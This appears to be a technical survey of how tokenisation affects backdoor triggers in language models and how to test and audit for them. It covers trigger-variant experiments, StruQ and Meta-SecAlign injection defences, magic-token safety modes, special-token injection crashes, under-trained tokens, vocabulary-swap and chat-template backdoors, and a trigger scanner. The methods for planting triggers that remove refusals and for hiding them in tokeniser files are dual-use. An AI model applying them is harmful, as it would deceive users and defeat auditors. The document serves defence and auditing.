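The best-known case occurs where the prompt ends and the model's answer begins. Hayase (2026), in *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems*, gives the example of a prompt that stops at "Hello wor". The tokeniser of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, splits this into "Hello" and "␣wor". In training, "␣world" was always a single token, so "␣wor" was never followed by "ld". The model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gives "␣world" a probability of 0.03, 60 times as high, although the prompt contains less information.

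Researchers call this the prompt boundary problem or the partial token problem. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) defines it as occurring when moving characters from the start of the continuation into the prompt changes the relative likelihoods of the possible continuations.

Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition, cutting it off after a complete word or punctuation mark but partway through a token. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 15% of the Chinese cases, compared with 94% when the supplied text stopped at the preceding token boundary. For program code, the figures were 5% and 88%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how the tokeniser usually splits text.

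A prompt that ends in a space could distort a trigger test when the planted behaviour is a fixed sentence. If that sentence normally starts with a token that includes the space before it, the model may fail to produce it even though the trigger worked. The problem is uncommon with English prompts, which usually end in a complete word with no space after it. It also doesn't arise with chat templates, because special tokens separate the prompt from the answer. It is more likely with models that have had no chat training, and in tests that supply the first words of the answer.

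Xu and colleagues also tested two remedies on Qwen3-32B. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model's continuation begin with the removed text. It raised accuracy to 99% in Chinese but only to 83% in German. ByteSampler, by Hayase and others, accounts for every valid token sequence that covers the prompt, and it reached 100% in Chinese, German and code. Both methods can change the tokens at the end of a prompt, so if the trigger is there, the tester should log the token ids after applying the remedy.

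### Choosing variants and controls

Once delivery is reliable, the tester can put different versions of the trigger into the same set of prompts. With "redfox" as the trigger, a basic set looks like this:

| Version | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| canonical segmentation | redfox | whether the trigger works at all |
| close alternative | red, fox | the effect of a small change of ids |
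| distant alternative | r, e, d, f, o, x | the effect of a large change of ids |
| edited text | Redfox | the effect of changing letters and ids together |
| near miss | redwolf | whether part of the trigger is enough |
| unrelated phrase | bluejay | whether any odd phrase is enough |
| no trigger | the prompt alone | the baseline rate |

Geh and colleagues measure the distance between two segmentations by counting the tokens inserted to turn the first into the second. Deletions are not counted. The distance from redfox to red + fox is two, and the distance from redfox to six single letters is six. Of the nine alternatives in the toy example, one is at distance two, two at three, three at four, two at five and one at six, so a random draw would pick the closest alternative only one time in nine. In longer texts, most segmentations are at a distance of roughly half the text's length, so the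 tester should choose a distance first and then sample from the segmentations at that distance.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows a simple way to choose prompts without a trigger. It pairs each of 100 triggered prompts with the same prompt minus the trigger, so the two groups differ only in the trigger.

The trigger phrase can also affect a model that has no backdoor. *BadEngram* (2026) studies a three-word trigger that makes a Qwen model answer harmful requests. It reports results on 115 test requests for the model with and without the backdoor, each tested with and without the trigger.

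| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| backdoored | 0.0% | 67.0% |

The clean model complied with nine requests when the phrase was present and three when it was absent. This difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, about 5 of the 67 points could come from the phrase itself rather than the planted behaviour.

A similar error is possible if a model responds to red + fox only because it would respond to almost anything. Testing unrelated phrases checks for this. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained models to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger appears, then replaced the trigger with each of 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. Many of these also stopped the models from refusing. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the candidates.

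Phrases that nearly match a trigger show which part of it the model has learned. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that using only one word of a three-word trigger lowered the activation rate from 99% to 21%. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested a larger set of 42 phrases on a small version of Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to take control of a model). The backdoor makes the model label an injection as harmless when the text begins with a reference to a section of one particular RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards.

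| Phrase at the start of the text | 20 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| trained trigger | 53% | 100% |
| trigger with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 43% | 100% |
| section of a different RFC | 26% | 96% |
| an RFC without a section | 20% | 90% |
| section of another kind of standard | 4% | 17% |
| random rare phrases | 1% | 3% |

With 50 examples, the model reacts to almost any RFC, so the section number hardly matters. The trigger also works entirely in lower case, which normally gives "RFC" different token ids. This is some evidence that the reaction doesn't depend on one exact sequence of ids, but every variant changes the text as well as the ids.

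The results don't carry over to other models. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same trigger, the model responded to the ordinary word "per" at the beginning and ignored the rest of the trigger. A different trigger in the Qwen model was sensitive to capitals. A set of near misses should therefore vary each part of the trigger in turn, since one can't tell in advance which part a model will respond to.

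### Whether the model still understands the prompt

Splitting a prompt into different tokens can make it harder for the model to understand, which may suppress the trained behaviour for a reason unrelated to the trigger. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models performed on 20 benchmarks when the whole input was split into smaller tokens than usual. The table gives the share of normal performance that each model kept.

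| Model | Random finer segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73% | 62% |

Models without instruction tuning did much worse. When they continued a prompt split into characters, fewer than a third of the words they wrote were common English words. Zheng and colleagues think these models treat the unusual tokens as misspellings and imitate them, while instruction-tuned models keep their answers separate from the style of the question.

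To limit this effect, the tester should change only the trigger's tokens and leave the rest of the prompt, including the template's special tokens, unchanged. As a further control, the tester can split a neutral word of similar length in the same prompts, leaving the trigger intact. If this lowers the activation rate as much as splitting the trigger does, the drop probably has little to do with the trigger's own token IDs.

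Splitting a prompt into different tokens can also help a model. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that OLMo-2-7B solved some programming problems only when they did this. They also measured how far the new split shifted the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and did the same for typing errors. As pre-training went on, both kinds of change shifted the state less in every layer except the last, where the shift grew. A tester with access to the model's internals can use the same measurement to see how far splitting a trigger moves the state, even when the activation rate is 0% or 100% and no longer shows small differences.

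### A matched training experiment

Tests on a finished model can show whether it reacts to a new segmentation of the trigger, but not how the segmentation used in training affected the result. Finding that out requires training otherwise identical models on different segmentations of the same trigger. This experiment is simple to design but has not yet been done.

The first model learns the behaviour from redfox as one token, the second from red + fox, and the third from equal numbers of both. The fourth trains on both forms but always with normal answers, like the control model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. All four models train on the same prompt text, and the first three also train on the same answers. The experimenter supplies the trigger's token ids directly in both training and testing, because ordinary training software would turn every "redfox" back into one token.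 The experimenter then tests each model on the same prompts with the trigger as one token, split into red + fox, split in a way that no model has trained on (such as re + d + fox), and left out.

| Model trained on the whole token | Model trained on the split form | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| reacts to both forms | reacts to both forms | the reaction depends on something the forms share, probably the rebuilt word |
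| reacts only to the whole token | reacts only to the split form | the reaction depends on the ids used in training |
| reacts only to the whole token | reacts to both forms | the first model learned something specific to the single token, perhaps in its embedding |
| reacts to both forms | reacts only to the split form | the second model learned one piece or the pair of pieces, which the single token doesn't contain |

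These interpretations hold only if the fourth model behaves normally when it receives red + fox. If it also shows the triggered behaviour, the unusual segmentation alone is enough to cause it.

The third model is useful to someone who wants a trigger to keep working when its tokens change, such as a developer with a deliberate control mode. If the model reacts to both trained forms but not to re + d + fox, it has probably memorised two patterns. If it reacts to re + d + fox and the first two models don't, training on varied forms has made the reaction more general.

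The experimenter can test the role of the embedding by repeating the training with the embedding table frozen. Backdoors can still form this way, as they did in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. If the first model reacts only to the whole token after ordinary training but to both forms after training with the table frozen, its dependence on the token probably comes from changes to the embedding.

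The number of poisoned examples matters because the third model is trained on only half as many examples of each form. In Lelle's experiments, 24 examples gave an average activation rate of 94%, while a single model trained on 10 examples reached only 2%. If 24 examples were split between two forms, the third model could look weak only because 12 examples of each are too few. It is safer to use far more examples than the behaviour needs, or to add a model trained on half as many examples of one form.

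Chance in training also affects the activation rate. In each of Lelle's training runs, a single number, the random seed, controlled the selection of poisoned examples, the starting weights and the order of the data. With 22 poisoned examples, the activation rate averaged 69% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Testing on a sample of only 60 prompts would account for about 6 of those points, so most of the variation came from training.

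*TokSuite* (2025), a set of models for comparing tokenisers, instead keeps the data order fixed when it changes the starting weights. The matched experiment can do the same, so that the four models for each seed share their starting weights, data order and choice of examples. It needs several seeds because a difference between two models might be due to chance in training.

### How many prompts are enough

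A trigger that never works in the test may still work sometimes. If the true activation rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no activation in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains compatible with the result, a one-sided 95% bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 100 prompts, this is 2.95%.

| Prompts without a single activation | Activation rate still possible |
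|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 3% success rate can matter when an attacker can retry, because fifty independent attempts have a 78% chance of at least one success.

The prompts have to be independent and similar to those the model will meet in use. Running one prompt 100 times with random sampling measures the rate for that prompt only, and without random sampling every run gives the same answer. The bound also covers only the segmentation tested. To make a claim about all segmentations of a long trigger, the tester has to sample segmentations at random too. If 100 random segmentations all fail on a given prompt, up to 3% of the possible ones might still work on it, and an attacker who can supply token ids needs only one that works.

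Testing two segmentations on the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the whole token activates the behaviour on 90 of 100 prompts and the split form on 78. If both activate it on 76 prompts, then only the whole token does so on 14 and only the split form on 2. If the two forms were equally effective, these 16 prompts should divide about evenly, and a division at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would have a probability of about 0.4%. Analysing the same results as two unrelated samples would give about 2%, which is weaker evidence.

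None of these calculations can correct for a trigger that didn't arrive. Let *d* be the share of prompts in which the trigger reaches the model, *a* the activation rate when it does, and *b* the rate when it doesn't. The test then measures

$$\text{observed rate}=d\,a+(1-d)\,b.$$

A backdoor that works 95% of the time when the model receives its trigger, and never activates otherwise, can look weak if the software cuts off most of the triggers. If only 21% reach the model, as in the trials with a trigger at the front, the observed rate would be 20%. If all the test prompts are long enough for the software to cut off the trigger, the observed rate is zero. The tester might then report, based on 100 prompts, that the rate is below 3%, although the model never received the trigger.

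The tester can avoid this mistake by using the log of token ids to count only the prompts in which the trigger was delivered. If 21 of 100 triggers were delivered and none worked, the bound is 13% rather than 3%. If none were delivered, there is no bound. The canonical trigger provides a second check if it is known to work in this model. If it also fails when sent through the same software, the tester should look for a fault in the test before calling the model safe.

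## Special, reserved and under-trained tokens as triggers

The triggers described so far are ordinary text, so anyone who can type a prompt can type them. A special token has an id that no sequence of merges produces. If the tokeniser is set up correctly, a developer can tie a behaviour to an id that users' text can't produce.

### One string, one id or several

Each special token has a written name, which software uses when it assembles a prompt as text. Suppose the developer of the toy tokeniser adds a special token named "@redfox@". When a user types those eight characters, the tokeniser can treat them in three ways.

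| Treatment | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| convert the name | the special token, as one id |
| read it as ordinary text | @, redfox, @ |
| reject it | nothing, because the program stops with an error |

Hugging Face's library converts the names of special tokens in input text into the tokens themselves by default, but a setting called `split_special_tokens` makes it treat the names as ordinary text. OpenAI's tiktoken rejects text containing these names unless the developer changes the default.

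If the tokeniser doesn't convert special-token names in users' text into ids, the special id reaches the model only when the application inserts it. The developer doesn't need to keep the name secret, because typing it doesn't produce the id. This protects a hosted service, but not a model that people run on their own machines. Depending on its training, the model may also react to the ordinary tokens @, redfox, @, which users can still type.

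### Reserved delimiters against prompt injection

Applications often give a model an instruction together with text from elsewhere, such as an email. If both arrive as one stream of ordinary tokens, an instruction hidden in the email looks much like the real one. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, separate the two with true special tokens. They took a common format that introduces each part of the prompt with hash marks, a word such as "instruction" and a colon, and replaced the hash marks, the colon and each of the format's three words with a reserved token.

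A new token has no learned embedding, and fine-tuning alone wasn't enough to learn one from scratch. The researchers therefore copied the embedding of the text the token replaced and let training adjust it.

Their software leaves conversion on and uses a filter to delete the names of reserved tokens from the data before tokenisation. The filter repeats until it finds no more names, because deleting one can join the two halves of another. The model then trains on a mixture of normal examples and examples whose data contains a second instruction, which the correct answer ignores.

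The table gives the share of 208 test prompts on which an injection succeeded.

| Injection | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second instruction only | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| fake answer and new instruction, real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| the same, most successful altered delimiters | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| text written by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
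| text optimised with access to the model's weights | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The alterations to the delimiters included changed capitals, typing errors and words with similar embeddings. Swapping in similar words still worked on 61% of prompts with the undefended Llama, but on none with the defended one. Changing the brackets or capitals in the reserved tokens' own names also failed every time, because the tokeniser encodes such variants as ordinary text.

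It is less clear how much of this comes from the reserved ids. Chen and colleagues also trained versions with text delimiters and with mixtures of the two kinds, using the same filter and training method. In all five versions, the strongest attack with real or altered delimiters succeeded on 1% of prompts. The version with only reserved tokens gave the best answers, with a 67.6% win rate against a reference model, compared with 66.0% for only text and 60.2% for the worst mixture. But the standard error is 0.7 points, so the lead over text is small.

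The filter and the training therefore seem to account for most of the measured security. The reserved ids still have a practical advantage, because a filter can delete their names without changing normal writing. StruQ's filter loses some of this advantage because it also deletes double hash marks, which are common in plain-text headings.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applies the same separation to larger models that use tools. Its chat template adds a third role, "input", for untrusted data, to the usual roles for the developer and the user. The paper doesn't specify which token ids mark this role. In Llama 3's standard format, a role's name is ordinary text between two special tokens, so the marker probably combines ordinary and special tokens. The defence depends on the special tokens, since the researchers assume that the software never lets text escape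 from its role.

Training Llama 3.3 70B on this format cut the success rate of injections from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo, a test with simulated tools. On SEP, a set of about 9,000 prompts that each contain a different injected instruction, the rate fell from 99.7% to 4.0%. For injections optimised with access to the weights, it fell from 98.1% to 47.1%. The marker reliably shows the model where untrusted text begins, but the model can still ignore it.

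Training can even fail to teach the model to use the marker at all. In one version, the model was meant to ignore instructions based on their role, but every simulated injection came at the end of the data, so it learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. When asked to read a file and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer. It completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's normal tasks, but this rose to 84.5% when the researchers moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the data.

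The corrected model also resisted injections in the middle of 11,000 news articles, a position that didn't occur in its training. Those injections succeeded on 52.9% of the articles with the original model and on none with the corrected one. This suggests that the corrected model now relies on the role.

### Switching a model's mode

A trigger can also select a mode for the whole conversation. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to behave in three ways. The model can answer safely and helpfully, answer without restrictions for the operator's own safety tests, or refuse. The operator's server sets the mode by adding a "magic token" to the system message, out of the user's sight.

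Despite the name, a magic token is a random string of eight letters and digits. The paper doesn't mention adding it to the vocabulary, so the tokeniser presumably splits it into several ordinary tokens. The original model wrote three answers to each prompt as training data, one for each mode. Ordinary fine-tuning then linked each kind of answer to its string.

The table shows what the English-language model did on average over five sets of test prompts.

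| Mode selected | Safe, helpful answer | Unsafe answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| unrestricted | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The unrestricted mode looks weaker than it is because one test set contains 250 harmless prompts, most of which the model answered. On the unsafe prompts in that set, it gave unsafe answers 71% of the time.

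Si and colleagues also tested a version trained on English and Chinese data, replacing the magic token with a random string in one condition and removing the system message in the other. They gave two points for a safe, helpful answer, one for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, and reported the total as a percentage of the maximum. On the English tests, this version scored 97.5% with the correct string for the safe mode, 94.0% without a system message and 90.8% with a random string. The researchers conclude that the model falls back to safe behaviour when the string is invalid.

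The averages are high, but on all nine test sets the model scored lower with a random string than with no system message. It may have learned that any odd string in that place calls for one of the three modes, or it may refuse more often, which would also lower its scores. The scores alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

The tests didn't include partial strings, other segmentations, or the correct string in a user's message. Because the model only had to distinguish three strings, it could do well in training by using just the first token of each. There are about 2.8 trillion strings of eight lower-case letters and digits, but Qwen's vocabulary has only about 150,000 tokens. If one token were enough, the secret would be far easier to guess than a full string. Training on decoys would discourage the model from relying on the first token. In a hosted service, a special token that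 users can't produce would remove the need for secrecy.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, propose such tokens after studying a backdoor whose trigger is one ordinary word, which may be more than one token, at the end of a prompt. The poisoned examples pair harmful requests that contain the trigger with the single word "Sure", so the training data contain no harmful answers. The fine-tuned Llama models learned to begin with "Sure" on nearly all triggered requests, and in 60% to 80% of cases they still went on to give a harmful answer. Without the trigger, that rate stayed below 15% for the smaller model. GPT-3.5 also learned to write "Sure", but stopped after that word.

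Common and rare trigger words worked about equally well. Because the switch was so reliable, Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could reserve visible control tokens for useful modes, such as one in which the model only reads files or only calls tools. Software would log each use of a token and restrict the output to a fixed format. They sketch this design but do not test it.

In their experiments, the training taught the models one polite word, but the Llama models also stopped refusing many harmful requests. Even when all the poisoned prompts were harmless, the trigger raised the smallest Llama model's rate of harmful answers from about 5% to 20%. A developer who trains a harmless mode should therefore also test how the model handles harmful requests in that mode.

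### How outside text can still reach the switch

These schemes fail if the software converts the names of special tokens in a user's message into the tokens themselves. *Token Injection*, a talk by Ding and Xu at the security conference Black Hat Europe, demonstrated this with models that accept pictures or video, which use special tokens as placeholders for images. When a plain text message contained the names of these tokens, the serving software converted them, looked for image data that didn't exist and crashed. One request crashed vLLM, a widely used program for running models. TensorRT-LLM took two, because the first only corrupted its internal state.

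One running copy of such a program often serves many users, so a crash can interrupt other people's work. Ding and Xu also searched automatically for ways to read or change other users' conversations, but found none.

The surrounding software causes this reaction, and no one trained the model to produce it. But the same conversion could let a user's text imitate the message boundaries that StruQ and Meta-SecAlign rely on. After reports in July and August 2025, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the developers of vLLM fixed the problem. The talk lists no response for four other serving programs.

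Ding and Xu estimate that almost no open models use Hugging Face's built-in protection, and note that serving software fails to start with it switched on. This may be because software commonly pastes the messages into the chat template as text and tokenises the whole result at once. Turning the protection on would then also split the template's own special tokens into ordinary ones, and the model would no longer receive the tokens that mark where messages begin and end.

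A safer method is to tokenise the template with conversion on and each message with conversion off, then join the lists of ids. The prompt boundary problem can recur where a message is next to ordinary text in the template, such as a line break, so the tester should compare the ids with those the model saw in training.

Filtering the names out of messages is easier to add to existing software, and Ding and Xu recommend it. However, it also changes documents that mention these names for good reason, such as a manual about tokenisers. Removing special tokens from the input gives only partial protection, because ordinary tokens with similar embeddings can partly take their place. A developer should therefore also train and test the model on these similar tokens, as StruQ did.

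Some services have deliberately tied a special behaviour to ordinary text. An earlier version of Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* gave a test string that made the company's service break off with a refusal, so that developers could check that their programs handled refusals correctly. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string worked wherever it appeared in the input, including documents, tool outputs and other people's messages. If an application stored the conversation and sent it again with each request, one copy of the string could block every later answer.

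Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a more serious case, in which a model audits documents or source code. The string in a document's comment could end the audit before any checks ran, and the record might look like a normal completion. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that refusals arrive as successful responses, so monitoring that only counts errors will miss them. An auditing program should mark any document that triggers a refusal as unchecked.

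Olejnik's term for the strings, "reserved keyword tokens", is probably wrong. A long string of letters and digits normally reaches a model as many ordinary tokens. Anthropic's page also introduced the string under refusals by a separate classifier, which it distinguishes from refusals by the model itself. The service may therefore have matched the text without the main model having been trained to react to it.

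*Blocking Claude* reports that, in tests on a web page, the string worked only inside a tag for computer code and had no effect in ordinary paragraphs. The software that converted the page to text may have caused this. According to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled the behaviour by May 2026, and the current documentation no longer mentions a test string.

### Under-trained tokens

A newly added special token starts with an embedding that training hasn't adjusted. Some ordinary tokens also end up with embeddings that training has barely adjusted. This happens when a string is common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to get its own token, but rare in the text used to train the model.

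Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made under-trained tokens widely known in early 2023. While studying the embeddings of an open model with much the same vocabulary as GPT-3, they found a group of strange tokens near the centre of all the embeddings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat these strings, the models gave evasive answers, insults or a different word. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", the answer was often "distribute". The string was the name of a Reddit user who took part in a counting forum, which probably explains why it was so common in the tokeniser's training data and so rare in the model's.

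This case allows a comparison between a whole token and a split one, because the name has its own token only when a space precedes it. Without the space, the model receives familiar pieces such as "Solid" and "Gold", and it should be able to handle the name like any other unusual name. Deleting the space also changes the text, though, so a clean test would keep the space and feed the model the name in pieces.

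Here the whole token causes the odd behaviour because the model has had little or no training on it, whereas a backdoor trigger works because the model was trained to respond to it. The comparison still suggests that a behaviour trained on an under-trained token would probably disappear when the same text is split into smaller tokens, because the model has had little chance to link the whole token to its pieces. The matched training experiment could test this.

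To find under-trained tokens, one can ask a model to repeat each token in its vocabulary and see where it fails. GlitchMiner, a method presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, reduces the number of tokens to try by looking for those that leave the model most uncertain about what to write next. It measures this uncertainty as entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where *p_i* is the probability that the model gives to token *i*. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, here bits.) If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is zero. If it considers 1,024 tokens equally likely, the entropy is 10 bits.

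Such a search could easily miss a backdoor. Once someone has trained a behaviour on an under-trained token, the model may respond to it with high confidence, which would make the entropy low. Failing the repetition test is a sign that a token has had too little training, but it doesn't show that someone has planted a behaviour on it.

GlitchCleaner, from the same conference, tries to repair the model so that it handles these tokens properly. *LiteToken*, by Sun and colleagues, instead removes rarely used leftovers from the tokeniser, so the same text is encoded as other tokens. Removing a token would also prevent anyone who can only type text from using it as a trigger. However, the token's embedding might remain in the model, and someone who can supply token ids could then still use it.

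Besides GPT-3, under-trained tokens occur in a wide range of open models, as Sander Land and Max Bartolo found in 2024. Leftover fragments such as "includ" in Qwen's vocabulary are likely candidates in newer models. The exact count depends on the threshold for too little training, and on whether the test requires the model to fail at repeating the token.

### Look-alike letters and the unknown token

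Older tokenisers also had a special token that users could produce without knowing its name. BERT's tokeniser replaces any word it can't build from its vocabulary with an "unknown" token, even if only one character is missing from the vocabulary. Replacing the "o" in "redfox" with a look-alike that the vocabulary lacks would leave the word looking the same on screen, but the model would receive only the id for "unknown".

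In 2021 Shaofeng Li and colleagues used the unknown token as a backdoor trigger. They replaced letters in a few words with look-alikes from other alphabets, so that a person would see normal words but the model would receive unknown tokens, and they trained the model to react to those tokens. The trigger didn't depend on which words were altered, because any word with an unsupported character gave the same id. Decoding the id therefore can't recover the word that the user wrote, and in principle a rare symbol in an innocent message could also activate the backdoor if it appeared in the right position.

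Byte-level tokenisers, which GPT-2 made popular, don't need an unknown token for text. Computers store each character as one or more bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 can represent any text. The Cyrillic letter that looks like "o" takes two bytes, so a byte-level version of the toy tokeniser would split the altered "redfox" into red, f, two byte tokens and x. A real vocabulary may have a single token for the Cyrillic letter. Someone can still train a model to react to that spelling, but a different look-alike produces different ids, and anyone with a log of the ids can tell exactly which character the user typed.

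## Checking a downloaded model for a changed tokeniser or an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads a model from a public site usually doesn't know whether it has a trigger, so they can't start by tracing a known trigger's token ids into the model. The download contains the model's weights, the tokeniser's files and often a chat template, and a change to any of them can plant a hidden behaviour. An audit should start with the files outside the weights, because they are small enough to compare exactly and the methods for examining the weights rely on them.

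### A changed vocabulary

The vocabulary file pairs each token with its id. If someone swaps the ids of two tokens, the weights stay the same but the model processes each token as if it were the other. In the toy tokeniser, after a swap of "red" and "fox", the tokeniser encodes "red fox" with the ids it previously used for "fox red". The text "redfox" has its own token, so the swap doesn't affect it.

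*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) tests two forms of this attack on older models such as BERT and GPT-2. One swaps a chosen word with another, for example a word of praise with a word of criticism. The other makes the tokeniser split a word differently and gives one of the new pieces the id of an unrelated word, so the model receives that unrelated word beside what is left of the original. In a translation test, the second form put an insult in front of a politician's name.

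The table gives the range of activation rates over three models for each task.

| Task | Swapped word | Inserted word |
|---|---|---|
| judging whether a text is positive or negative | 78–87% | 70–97% |
| finding names in news articles | 100% | 80–92% |
| translating English news into German | 100% | 100% |

The model always fails to find a swapped name because the name never reaches it. In the first task, the rest of the sentence can outweigh the altered word. On one of that task's two collections of texts, every activation rate is a multiple of 1/32, so the researchers probably used only 32 sentences.

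The damage to texts without the chosen words was slight. Their translations were as good as before. On the first task, swapping words lowered the score on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points out of 100. Inserting three words lowered it by up to 4.5 points, probably because the new pieces also appeared in ordinary words.

This attack needs no training, so a search of the weights would find nothing. Huang and colleagues suggest that public sites verify who uploads a model or run large-scale tests on every upload, though they note that such tests take a lot of resources and guarantee nothing. Comparing the vocabulary with the original takes far fewer resources.

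### Comparing the tokeniser with the original

The auditor should get the original files from the organisation that released the model, not from the person who uploaded the copy. Comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file's contents, shows whether two files are identical. If the hashes differ, the auditor can compare each token's id, the order of the merges, the special tokens, and the rules for normalising and splitting text. Every difference needs an explanation, but some are harmless. For example, saving a file in another layout changes its hash, and a developer may have added special tokens for a new purpose.

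Next, the auditor runs the same reference text through both tokenisers and compares the ids. This can reveal differences caused by the tokeniser program rather than its files, such as those between tiktoken and a strict BPE tokeniser. The text should include names, capitals, numbers, program code, accents and several scripts. Even a long text exposes only changes to the words it contains, and a swap may affect just two tokens out of 150,000, so it is sensible to also test the text of every vocabulary entry, with and without a leading space.

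Turning the ids back into text is not a sufficient test, because the tokeniser decodes with the same altered list and so reverses the swap. The altered toy tokeniser encodes "red fox" with the ids in the wrong order, but still decodes them to "red fox". A swap could also go unnoticed in conversation, because if the model repeats the word it received, the user sees the word they typed.

These comparisons assume the original is sound. If the organisation that trained the model also planted the change, there may be no clean version to compare with. The auditor can still look up the token ids of important words and check that the model treats them as expected, for example by asking for definitions or translations.

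### Reading the chat template

A chat template is a small program, usually written in Jinja, that comes with the tokeniser. It adds special tokens to the prompt and can add any other text, and users normally don't see the result. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a chat template to plant a backdoor without changing the weights or the vocabulary. Their template adds a sentence to the system message telling the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain word or phrase.

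Wang and colleagues tested the attack on six open and three closed models, using five text classification datasets. They report activation rates of up to 100%, though the typical rate could be much lower. Hugging Face's checks did not flag the altered tokenisers, and a language model asked to judge the templates caught only a small fraction.

The hidden sentence is in every prompt, even without the trigger, so an auditor can find it by processing a harmless conversation with the downloaded template, decoding the final ids and comparing the text with what the original template produces. But Jinja supports conditions, so a template could add the sentence only when a message contains the trigger. The auditor would then find nothing unusual in a harmless conversation and would have to read the template itself.

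The conditions in an ordinary chat template mainly check who is speaking and whether the model has tools. A condition that checks for a particular phrase in a message is suspicious, though some are legitimate, such as those used to remove a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Any fixed sentence in the template that the developer's documentation doesn't mention also needs explaining.

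A Jinja condition compares letters before tokenisation, so it works however the tokeniser splits the phrase, but a test for "redfox" would normally miss "Redfox". An instruction in the prompt instead relies on the model to recognise the phrase, and a capable model would probably accept both spellings. In either case, the simplest remedy is to replace the template with the original.

### How the number of tokens affects a search

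If the other files are in order, the auditor has only the weights left to check. The most direct method is to try every possible trigger and watch the model's answers. A vocabulary of *V* tokens gives *V*^*k* sequences of *k* tokens. The table uses the 49,152-token vocabulary of SmolLM2, a family of small open models, and assumes the auditor can test 1,000 candidates a second.

| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates | Time needed |
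|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,152 | 49 seconds |
| 2 | 2.4 billion | 28 days |
| 3 | 119 trillion | about 3,800 years |
| 4 | 5.8 quintillion | about 185 million years |

These counts include sequences that the tokeniser never produces from typed text, such as red + fox in the toy example. Leaving them out shortens the search, but searching four-token sequences would still take far too long. A trigger that takes two tokens in one model may take four in another and be far harder to find this way.

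Searching single tokens is quick, and it's worth trying because part of a trigger can sometimes work on its own. The search also produces false leads, such as the many unrelated tokens that worked in tests by Hughes and colleagues.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, take candidate triggers from text the model has memorised instead of searching the vocabulary. Their scanner first gives the model only the part of the chat template that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with the kind of text that followed in training, which often includes complete poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied text. In models whose hidden behaviour was the fixed hostile sentence, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. In models trained to write insecure code,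 it appeared in 42% and 51%.

The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step. Because the scanner compares characters when it looks for recurring strings, it can find a trigger even when neighbouring text has changed some of the trigger's tokens.

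In the third step, the scanner tokenises the strings and extracts every sequence of 2, 5 or 10 neighbouring tokens. A string of 20 tokens gives only 46 candidates. The scanner puts each candidate *x* in front of a few general prompts and averages a score over them:

$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The three Greek letters are fixed weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. The attention term measures attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended to each other but received little attention from the rest of the prompt. A meaningless string might also receive little attention, so the score must also include evidence that the candidate changes the output.

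The entropy term provides some of the evidence for a trigger, because entropy falls when a backdoor forces the model to output a fixed sentence. The divergence term falls when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. Further penalties keep the scanner from choosing candidate triggers that only make the model stop early or repeat one token.

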